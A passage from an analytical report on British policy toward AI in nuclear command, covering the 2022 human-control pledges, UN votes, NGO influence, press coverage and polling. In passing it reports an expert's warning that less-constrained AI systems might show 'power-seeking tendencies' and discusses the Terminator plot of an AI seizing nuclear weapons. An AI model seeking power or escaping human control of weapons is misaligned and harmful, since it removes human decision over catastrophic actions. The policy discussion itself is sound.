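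On 29 July 2022 Britain made a second, differently worded promise in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a joint working paper with France and the United States for that year's NPT conference. The three governments promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions about using nuclear weapons, and called this long-standing policy. Their ministers referred to the paper in a joint statement that the UK government published in August. The paper does not mention AI, but the three governments have since used this promise as their answer on the subject.

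### What the promises allow

The June pledge concerns who decides to launch nuclear weapons. A prime minister who ordered a launch after reading an AI-written summary of an AI-generated warning would still have political control of the weapons. The July promise goes further because it also covers the actions that inform the decision. Read literally, it would apply to some software that the June pledge does not cover.

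| Use of AI | June 2022 pledge | July 2022 promise |
|---|---|---|
| Launching weapons without a human decision | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Reporting an attack to the Prime Minister with no officer checking it | Allowed | Ruled out, if the report counts as critical |
| Filtering sensor data before officers see it | Allowed | Unclear |
| Suggesting a response that officers can question and reject | Allowed | Allowed |
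| Forecasting repairs | Allowed | Allowed |

The three governments did not define "critical" in their paper, so an official could argue that sorting radar data is routine and that only the final assessment of an attack is critical. But a false warning can begin during the sorting, and the officer who makes the final assessment may never see the data the software discarded.

Ministers have used the looser June pledge at home, in Baroness Goldie's answer in 2023, the reply to the Lords committee in February 2024 and the later written answers. Its wording changed only once, in 2025, from "any use" to "any potential application", which makes no difference to what the software may do. Abroad, Britain has repeated the stricter July sentence, most recently in October 2025, when the three governments called it a long-standing "commitment" instead of a policy.

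Parliament has therefore heard only the weaker of Britain's two promises. An MP who wants more than the standard answer could ask about the stronger one, and in particular which actions the ministry considers critical to informing a decision. Ministers could answer in general terms without describing any particular system.

The July promise also fits the F-35A jets and their American bombs better than the June pledge, which covers only "our nuclear weapons". The United States joined the July promise, so both governments that would have to consent to a British nuclear mission have made the same commitment.

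In the July paper, the three governments also said they would keep procedures that allow leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". If they meant it, this may matter more than either promise about human control. The participants in Pugwash's Rome workshop thought control was only nominal if a leader had no time to think, and political control alone doesn't guarantee that time.

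China and the United States promised less in November 2024, when Xi and Biden affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" but did not mention the information used to make it. Britain's July promise is therefore quite demanding compared with what other nuclear-armed states have been willing to say. Outsiders still cannot tell how the ministry applies it.

### Did an NGO suggest either promise?

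The timing suggests that the groups that have done most on the subject had little influence on the 2022 policy. ELN's project on AI in nuclear command and the Lords inquiry both came a year later, in 2023. Article 36 had made the phrase "human control" familiar to diplomats long before 2022, but that is a weak form of influence, and the group was writing about conventional weapons.

BASIC has a somewhat better claim to have influenced policy. In October 2021 it and a University of Birmingham institute held a one-day discussion at the British Academy for people who work on British nuclear policy. Participants asked how Britain could fulfil its nuclear responsibilities more effectively, and whether it had any towards other nuclear-armed states (Cervasio 2022). BASIC published the report, *Exploring the United Kingdom's Nuclear Responsibilities*, in March 2022. Four months later the three governments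 described themselves as "responsible custodians of nuclear weapons" and listed their responsible practices.

The wording is similar, but Russia's conduct is a simpler explanation for it than the influence of a London seminar. Russia had invaded Ukraine in February and made nuclear threats, and the three governments repeatedly contrasted their own conduct with Russia's "irresponsible" rhetoric.

Officials could also have heard such ideas elsewhere. CSIS's *European Trilateral Track 2 Nuclear Dialogues* (2022) describes yearly unofficial talks among American, British and French experts, in which serving senior officials from all three governments routinely took part. That year's unofficial participants called the three countries "responsible stewards of the nuclear order". An expert at those talks could have suggested the sentence on human control, or an official could have tried it out on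 the experts. Only the drafting papers would show where the sentence came from. The three governments described the policy as long-standing, which suggests that they thought they were writing down existing practice.

### Why did Britain vote against resolution 80/23?

In autumn 2025 Mexico proposed a resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Klare (2025) describes it in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* as the General Assembly's first attempt to address the risks.

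Governments made modest requests in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). They demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), including systems that contain AI, until the world eliminates nuclear weapons. They urged nuclear-weapon states that had not done so to publish policies affirming and implementing this principle, and to rule out systems that decide on nuclear use by themselves. They invited those states to report on their measures voluntarily, "without prejudice to national security". They also called for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026.

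Mexico's text would have let a state keep a great deal of AI in its warning systems. It fell well short of the demands of the Lords committee, which had wanted Britain to lead efforts to prohibit AI in NC3 altogether, and of CND, which wanted AI out of every related system. The text's preamble even quoted the promise that Britain and France had made in July 2022.

The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The First Committee, which considers disarmament resolutions before the full Assembly votes on them, had approved it earlier in the autumn by 115 votes to 8, also with 44 abstentions.

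France explained the vote on behalf of all three Western nuclear powers. France, the United Kingdom and the United States' *Explanation of vote* (2025) covers nine texts and gives the reasons for opposing this one in a single sentence, which says the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of the use of artificial intelligence ...". The three states then repeated the July 2022 promise.

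The complaint has some basis. Two paragraphs of Mexico's text cover dangers such as malfunction, hacking, hallucinations and shorter decision times. The only benefits it mentions are for disarmament, such as checking that states have given up their weapons. The Ministry of Defence argued in 2022 that AI could also improve nuclear decisions, but the text does not mention this possibility.

That is still a weak reason to vote no, because governments that find a text unbalanced can abstain, as China did. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, noted that China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states. Pakistan, which also abstained, thought the text ignored risks outside NC3 and differences in how nuclear-armed states run their systems. Russia opposed the text because it wanted the nuclear-weapon states to discuss the matter among themselves first.

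The votes on individual paragraphs only slightly narrow down what Britain objected to. Britain, France, Russia and the United States had asked for votes on the text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*. Governments voted on the text as a whole and separately on two paragraphs. One was about the technical limits of AI, including hallucinations, and passed the Assembly by 104 to 7 with 47 abstentions. The other put the subject on the 2026 agenda and passed by 104 to 8 with 44 abstentions. Britain's vote shows that it would not accept this text as the place to affirm human control, but not that it opposes human control, since there was no separate vote on the text's demand for it.

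The vote also fits poorly with the 2022 strategy. In that strategy, the ministry promised to promote international dialogue on AI-related strategic risks, including with states that have no nuclear weapons, and Resolution 80/23 offered that kind of dialogue.

British campaigners could now ask a minister who had promised human control in Parliament why Britain had voted against it in New York. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, which covers the UN's disarmament meetings for an international audience of campaigners, reported the committee vote and named Britain among the opponents. But CND posted nothing about AI on its nuclear weapons page in the months when Britain twice voted against the text.

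### The vote on the effects of nuclear war

A year earlier, a British group did respond when Britain opposed a text on a less technical subject, the effects of nuclear war. On 1 November 2024 the First Committee voted to set up an independent panel of 21 scientists to study them, with a report due in 2027. Ireland and New Zealand led the proposal. According to UNA-UK, 144 states voted in favour, including China and eight of Britain's NATO allies, while Britain, France and Russia voted against.

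In *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear*, Britain's disarmament ambassador, David Riley, told the committee that governments had recognised the horror of nuclear war since they wrote the NPT in 1968. He said that a panel on the subject "could not produce 'new' evidence" and that its aims were ill-defined. He also hoped that voluntary contributions would cover its cost.

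UNA-UK called this view short-sighted. It argued that up-to-date research on radiation, food shortages and a possible nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities cools the climate, would help governments make policy and control arms. It thought the vote had isolated Britain unnecessarily and pointed readers to a letter from MPs urging David Lammy, then Foreign Secretary, to reconsider.

UNA-UK had the stronger argument, as the three governments' own statement a year later helps to show. They said they could not support several other resolutions because of the implication that *any* use of nuclear weapons would bring devastation on all mankind. Their objection is a claim about how the effects vary with the size of an attack. Scientists can study that, and the panel's remit covers local and regional effects as well as global ones. If Britain believes that a small nuclear war would differ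 greatly from a large one, it can't also maintain that there is nothing left to find out. The question matters more now that Britain is buying jets to carry nuclear bombs.

Riley's argument about the panel's likely effect on disarmament was stronger. No nuclear-armed state keeps its weapons because it underestimates the harm they do, and another report may not persuade any of them to disarm.

Britain accepted in the 2024 vote that nuclear war would be terrible, and in the 2025 vote that humans must control nuclear weapons, but both times it opposed a process that would have examined the issue further. UNA-UK's criticism in 2024 evidently did not deter ministers from taking much the same approach in 2025.

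### From Geneva to the boycott of December 2026

The discussion continued, but Britain's nuclear policy contributed little to it. In 2026 governments met in Geneva for talks on military AI that the Assembly had ordered in a separate resolution. They mostly discussed conventional war, but the Arms Control Association (2026) reported that some participants warned that putting AI into nuclear command could cause escalation. Many stressed that humans, not machines, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

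In the week that Andy Burnham spoke to the Liaison Committee about human control of AI in general, the members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) held their first review conference at the UN. Karim (2026) reports in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* that experts at an earlier meeting had warned about AI and rising military budgets.

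On 4 December the treaty's 75 parties called on all nuclear-armed countries to ensure human control of their weapons, and warned about the risks of building AI and other new technologies into nuclear command. Almost 150 countries attended, including 46 observers and those that had only signed the treaty, according to an Associated Press report carried in 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

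Britain could have replied that it already complies with the main demand. It has promised human political control since 2022, and the parties' call did not require it to accept the treaty. But a British diplomat who attended would have had to make that case to states that had just spent a week discussing the harm nuclear weapons do. Britain, France and the United States also say they do not regard the treaty as an effective disarmament measure.

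Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), claimed that the conference had influenced the nuclear powers anyway. She pointed out that Britain had opened an inquiry into its nuclear test veterans the week before, and that France had extended its compensation law for victims of its own tests that week, 95.5 WSB reported. She said both governments knew this was a key issue for the conference.

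Parke's evidence is only that the dates coincide. The conference may have affected the timing, but British veterans and their supporters had been pressing the government for years and seem a more likely cause than a meeting the government refused to attend. UNA-UK and Article 36 had also published a briefing on the legacy of British tests in Kiribati. If civil society did help bring about the inquiry, it did so on a subject with identifiable victims and a specific request that ministers could grant. Campaigners on nuclear AI have neither advantage, because the harm is hypothetical and the systems are secret.

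### Alliance, caution or low cost?

Pressure from NGOs, loyalty to Washington and Paris, military caution and the pledge's modest requirements are all plausible explanations for Britain's behaviour. The voting record helps to distinguish between them, especially if it includes the wider resolution on military AI that led to the Geneva exchanges.

| UN vote | Britain | France | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
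| Panel on the effects of nuclear war, November 2024 | Against | Against | Did not vote against |
| AI in NC3, December 2025 | Against | Against | Against |
| Military AI in general, December 2025 | Neither opposed nor abstained | Neither opposed nor abstained | Against |

Loyalty to Washington explains only the middle row. The United States had supported a resolution on military AI in general in 2024, but changed its vote under President Trump. Klare reports that the American delegation feared a "global governance regime" for the technology. Britain did not follow, nor did it join the United States in voting against the Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons that day. British diplomats are evidently free to disagree with Washington about AI when nuclear weapons aren't the main subject.

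Britain's record matches France's more closely, since the two voted the same way each time. They are also the two nuclear-armed states in western Europe, with much smaller arsenals than America's and similar reasons to dislike UN scrutiny, so they might have voted alike without consulting each other. The joint working paper and explanation show that they did coordinate, but this may have affected their wording more than their votes.

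Having nuclear weapons predicts how a state voted on AI in NC3 better than any alliance does. None of the nine nuclear-armed states supported the resolution. Russia and North Korea, neither of them a British ally, joined Britain in voting against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. RSIS argues that the opponents were guarding against new expectations about their conduct, which even a non-binding text can create. Britain's refusal to define autonomous weapons, for fear that a definition would help bring about a ban, supports this reading. A UN demand for "human control and oversight" could lead to similar arguments about what the words require.

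Military caution explains the pledge well enough. The Royal Navy doesn't need a computer that launches missiles by itself, because a hidden submarine can wait for orders, and officers have strong professional reasons to want what the 2022 working paper calls "persistent positive control" over nuclear weapons. But caution doesn't explain the 2025 vote. A cautious ministry should have been comfortable with a demand for human oversight, especially when reporting was voluntary and the text made an exception for national security.

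The pledge also required no change in practice. Only the Prime Minister could authorise nuclear use before June 2022, and the same is true today. The ministry did not have to remove any software or accept an inspection. The pledge does rule out a British system that would retaliate automatically, it would embarrass a future government that wanted one, and diplomats can ask Russia to match it. But because it required no change, it is poor evidence that anyone, inside or outside government, persuaded ministers to change policy.

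Two explanations together fit the record best. Britain readily states a principle it already follows because doing so requires little change, and it objects when other countries want to help decide what the principle means because that could create new expectations. Mexico or another sponsor could test this account by adding a paragraph to the resolution on the benefits of AI in warning systems. If Britain still voted no, its stated objection could not have been the main one.

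NGO pressure is the weakest explanation for British policy. The groups wanted ministers to explain how human control works in practice, which they have not done. The groups also wanted Britain to support UN work on nuclear risk, but it voted against the panel in 2024 and the AI resolution in 2025. Questions from peers and MPs have made ministers repeat the pledge more often, which makes it a little harder to drop.

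## Do these groups change what the public hears and thinks?

British groups affect what the public hears about military AI, mainly by giving reporters experts to quote and documents to write about. There is no good evidence that they have changed what people think about AI and nuclear weapons, partly because pollsters have hardly asked about the subject.

### Two reports of one answer

Two websites gave very different accounts of Lord Coaker's answer to Lord West in February 2025. The UK Defence Journal opened with the government's commitment to human political control and quoted only Coaker. It added that Britain maintains AI "will not replace human authority" in nuclear decisions. That is slightly firmer than Coaker's written answer, which promised only political control.

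The Canary put the word "catastrophic" in its headline, and Pashby soon turned to the *Terminator* films, in which an AI in charge of American nuclear weapons becomes self-aware and tries to wipe out humanity. Pashby printed Coaker's reply and then quoted West, Alice Saltini and CND's Sophie Bolt, who all found it inadequate. Pashby attributes the film comparison to an AI expert, evidently Saltini, but it isn't in her quotes. She warned that AI systems with more freedom to act might show "power-seeking tendencies", so the comparison has some basis. But most of her objections were about hallucinations, opaque models and hacking.

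The Defence Journal told its readers about the pledge but not why anyone doubted it. The Canary explained the doubts, after a film synopsis. NGOs made the difference, because without Saltini and Bolt, Pashby would have had only a worried peer to set against the minister.

The Defence Journal's readers mentioned the films anyway. In the comments, one was relieved that AI wouldn't send a robot back in time to kill Sarah Connor, the heroine of *The Terminator*, and others quoted *WarGames* and *Dr. Strangelove*. When Langford covered Luke Pollard's later answer for the same site, again quoting only the minister, the first comment mentioned Sarah Connor. Another reader was depressed that so many people confused language models with general intelligence. The Canary's two commenters, who had just read about *The Terminator*, worried instead about hackers and erratic software. A few comments can't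 represent the public, but they suggest that people will think of these films whether or not a campaigner mentions them.

CND (2025) passed the Canary's story on to supporters in its weekly press digest, which Salisbury CND posted on its website. The digest repeated only West's warning and the film synopsis. It left out the best point in the article, a question from Bolt, CND's own general secretary, about how far a prime minister's decision would depend on information from AI.

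### When an NGO makes the news

Drone Wars UK has drawn more public attention with documents than with comment. In 2023 it obtained the titles of 73 military AI projects under the Freedom of Information Act, and Metro published a long article about them, which Simpet Group republished. The projects included drone swarms, a crewless submarine and software to speed up decisions in land warfare. The Ministry of Defence had claimed more than 200 AI programmes in its strategy a year earlier, but it told Drone Wars UK that it kept no central list and suggested that some projects were too secret to name.

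The group's director, Chris Cole, told Metro that the projects were the building blocks of "killer robots". The phrase probably helped to sell the story, but it also gave the ministry an easy reply. A spokesperson called the claims exaggerated and said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no plans to develop them. This did not answer Cole's other complaint, that the ministry had promised transparency and then released the list only after a long dispute. The article did not mention nuclear weapons.

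The policy institutes also appear in national newspapers, though usually on more familiar nuclear subjects than AI. In July 2026 The Telegraph featured RUSI in an article on what Andy Burnham should do about the rising risk of nuclear war. The passage RUSI reproduced in *The risk of nuclear war is rising* (2026) is about whether Britain could build a new nuclear system without slowing the renewal of Trident. AI in nuclear command is as hard for reporters to cover as for CND to protest against, because the systems are secret.

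### What Britons think of military AI

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the most detailed recent survey, which covered nine countries. Early in 2026 the polling company Ipsos asked 1,000 people in Britain how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely").

| Use of AI | Average British rating |
|---|---|
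| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.08 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes in combat | 4.94 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 |
| Identifying potential targets for air strikes | 4.67 |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | 4.45 |
| Automatically detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 |

Of the nine countries, only Britain had an average rating for the last use below 4, the middle of the scale. But the margin of error is about 0.14, so British opinion may be evenly balanced. Almost a quarter of the British sample gave no rating for that use.

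The same people agreed very strongly (6.13 out of 7 on average) that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. They were much less sure when the question described a defence system on a battlefield. A campaign could quote the first result and the ministry the second, and both would be accurate.

People were also fairly comfortable with AI that suggests attacks for humans to approve. Saltini and Bolt see serious danger in that kind of advice when the weapons are nuclear. The survey had no question about nuclear weapons, so it can't show whether the public would agree with them.

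Across the nine countries, people who thought AI was good for society were much more likely to support its military use. Moral opposition to autonomous weapons lowered support for the fully autonomous system but made almost no difference to support for the six uses taken together. People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive, perhaps because they wanted their own side to have such a powerful technology. These are correlations, but they give campaigners reason to doubt that frightening people about AI will turn them against its military use.

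In a survey of 2,052 adults in Great Britain from 3 to 5 November 2025, more than half of every age group supported British investment in AI and autonomous systems (Allison, *Polling shows Britons feel less safe than five years ago*). The report doesn't give the exact question.

### What Britons think of nuclear weapons

British opinion on nuclear weapons depends heavily on whether other countries would disarm too. YouGov's *Part five*, which describes its 2024 survey on NATO and war, reports that 66% of respondents thought no nation should have the weapons. In the same survey, 65% said nuclear-armed countries should give them up if all the others did the same, and only 11% said they should do so regardless. While 83% thought it unacceptable for Britain to use nuclear weapons first, 55% would support using them in response to a nuclear attack.

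The answers are less favourable to CND when the question is about Britain's own weapons. In January 2024, 42% of respondents wanted to replace Trident with an equally powerful system when it reached the end of its useful life, and 15% wanted Britain to give up nuclear weapons completely, according to Statista. In September 2025 the consultancy PwC surveyed 3,000 people aged 16 and over. Its *Forces for Change* reports that 58% favoured remaining a nuclear power for the next 20 years.

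Pollsters ask about nuclear decisions, but not about the role of computers in them. On 18 June 2026 YouGov (2026) asked 8,029 adults which of the four traditional secret orders they would give Britain's submarines in case a nuclear strike destroyed the government. No more than a third chose any one answer.

### An experiment on automated nuclear weapons

There is no known ordinary British poll on AI in nuclear decisions from 2024 to 2026. The closest evidence is a set of experiments by two American political scientists, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*. They tested whether a government could make a nuclear threat more believable by handing the launch decision to a machine.

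In a September 2023 experiment, 800 British adults imagined that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. Everyone first read a vague warning from Vladimir Putin to NATO. About half, chosen at random, then read that Putin would decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft. The others read that an AI system would launch one automatically in that case. People in the second group put the chance of a Russian nuclear attack about 12 percentage points higher. They were also more willing to back down, with 20% strongly opposed to crossing Putin's line, compared with 11% of the first group.

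Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment with about 1,060 adults in February 2024, using milder wording, and with 117 MPs that October. They describe the advantage of automated threats across the three studies as somewhat inconsistent. Members of the public thought an automated system more likely to cause an accidental launch, but the MPs did not. The sample of MPs could have been too small to detect a modest effect, but if the difference is real, MPs need more persuading than the public about the risk of accidents.

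In the first experiment, an explicit nuclear threat from Russia, whether or not it was automated, reduced support for nuclear disarmament compared with the vague warning. Abolitionists who describe a frightening automated Russian nuclear system may therefore strengthen the case for Trident.

### Has campaigning changed anyone's mind?

None of these surveys links opinion to campaigning. Schwartz and Horowitz showed that reading a few sentences can immediately change people's answers, but those sentences were about Putin, and the study did not test briefings from CND or the European Leadership Network.

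Polling trends don't help much either. YouGov's results on nuclear weapons in 2024 were very similar to those from April 2022. For example, 36% had considered what they would do in a nuclear attack, against 35% in the earlier study, described in YouGov's *Part three*. Steady opinion could mean that campaigns had no effect, or that they offset the effect of Russia's war in Ukraine.

Polls on autonomous weapons go back further, but their questions differ. In 2013, soon after the launch of Stop Killer Robots, YouGov found that 44% supported Britain signing a ban and 27% opposed it. In a poll that Amnesty International (2019) publicised, 54% of British respondents opposed the weapons themselves. Someone can oppose a weapon and still doubt that a treaty would stop Russia from building it, so the ten-point difference is not evidence that opposition grew.

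News events could also explain any change in public opinion. In 2026, with wars in Ukraine and Iran, most Britons thought a world war was likely within a decade, according to GB News' *Majority of Britons believe World War 3 likely to erupt*. Such widespread fear could easily hide the effect of a briefing paper.

The groups mostly use polls to support their arguments. CND's *Polling* publicises a YouGov survey of 3,527 adults from August 2023 in which 59% opposed "allowing the US to station nuclear weapons in Britain". British Pugwash commissioned its own survey of 2,320 adults in January 2023. The topics listed in its *UK public opinion survey on nuclear weapons issues, 2023* (2023) include Trident, the warhead stockpile and American weapons in Britain, but not AI.

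A group could measure its own influence by showing a random half of a sample its article on AI in nuclear command and the other half only the minister's answer, then asking both the same questions that day and again a month later. It would need about 1,600 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. That total of about 3,200 is larger than the sample in most commercial polls, but less than half the number of people YouGov asked about the submarine orders.

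### Reaching people without the press

Campaigners also try to reach people directly. CND does this through its local groups, digest and protests, such as the inflatable mushroom cloud in Liverpool, and it has long offered workshops to schools. BASIC aims at a more specialised audience, with expert masterclasses for its Emerging Voices Network and a podcast called *NukeChat*. In November 2025 it published an interview with Michael Mears, the writer and performer of *The Mistake*, a play about the bombing of Hiroshima.

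BASIC lists these activities without audience figures, and CND's digest has no readership figure. The European Leadership Network's figure of 5,108 newsletter subscribers is a rare exception, and many of those subscribers probably work in the field already. A masterclass for thirty young specialists might matter more in the long run than a protest seen by thousands, if some of the thirty later advise ministers. BASIC would have to follow their careers to show that.

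### Should the ministry ask the public?

The Lords committee on AI in weapons thought the government was partly responsible for informing the public. It wanted ministers to seek "public confidence and democratic endorsement" for military AI, especially autonomous weapons, and to increase public understanding of them, according to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*. The peers saw "no sign of a move towards democratisation of this debate", as quoted by Drone Wars UK.

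In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), the Ministry of Defence said that consulting or polling the public was "not widespread practice within Defence" and that the nature of its work limited how far it could engage with outsiders. It said it relied instead on its ethics panel, public events, academics and civil society groups, and on research by others, such as a yearly government survey of attitudes to data and AI.

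Secrecy is a good reason not to consult the public about a particular weapon, but the ministry could still ask about principles. Ipsos asked the public six questions about military AI without revealing anything secret. The ministry could more reasonably object that many people have no settled view on such an unfamiliar subject, as the missing answers in that survey suggest. That calls for a slower consultation, in which people hear evidence before giving an opinion. In the Lords debate of April 2024, Lord Holmes pointed to Baroness Warnock's commission on IVF, which he credited with helping to make a frightening technology an ordinary part of life.

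Lord Lisvane, the committee's chair, was not satisfied with the ministry's reply. He told the same debate that any autonomous weapon needed democratic endorsement, as Parallel Parliament records. But the committee's recommendation on public engagement was about autonomous weapons, so ministers could have accepted it in full without consulting the public about AI in nuclear command.

### Does *The Terminator* help?

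Technology's Legal Edge's *Building a smarter smartbomb* (2024), a post on a legal blog, calls the fascination with science fiction a "lazy" way to look at AI, though it concedes that some of the ideas may be coming true. The more serious complaint is that films like *The Terminator*, in which a machine takes over the weapons, direct attention to the wrong danger. Ministers already promise to prevent such a takeover, and the public already believes that machines shouldn't decide whether to use weapons. Ministers can therefore answer a campaign against it by repeating their pledge. They would find it much harder to explain how a prime minister with ten minutes to decide could tell that an AI's warning was false.

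Few people are likely to read about data corruption in early-warning systems, and film imagery might plausibly draw them in with a familiar story. Neither the Canary nor the Defence Journal gives readership figures that would test this. The Canary went on to discuss the problem of bad advice, but readers of CND's digest saw only the opening, which contained the film reference and not the argument.

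*WarGames* would be a better film for campaigners to cite. For much of it, American officers watch a Soviet attack that exists only in a computer simulation, and they come close to retaliating. Humans are still in charge, but they are acting on false information from a computer. Campaigners could make the same point with Stanislav Petrov's false alarm, which really happened and takes only a few sentences to describe.
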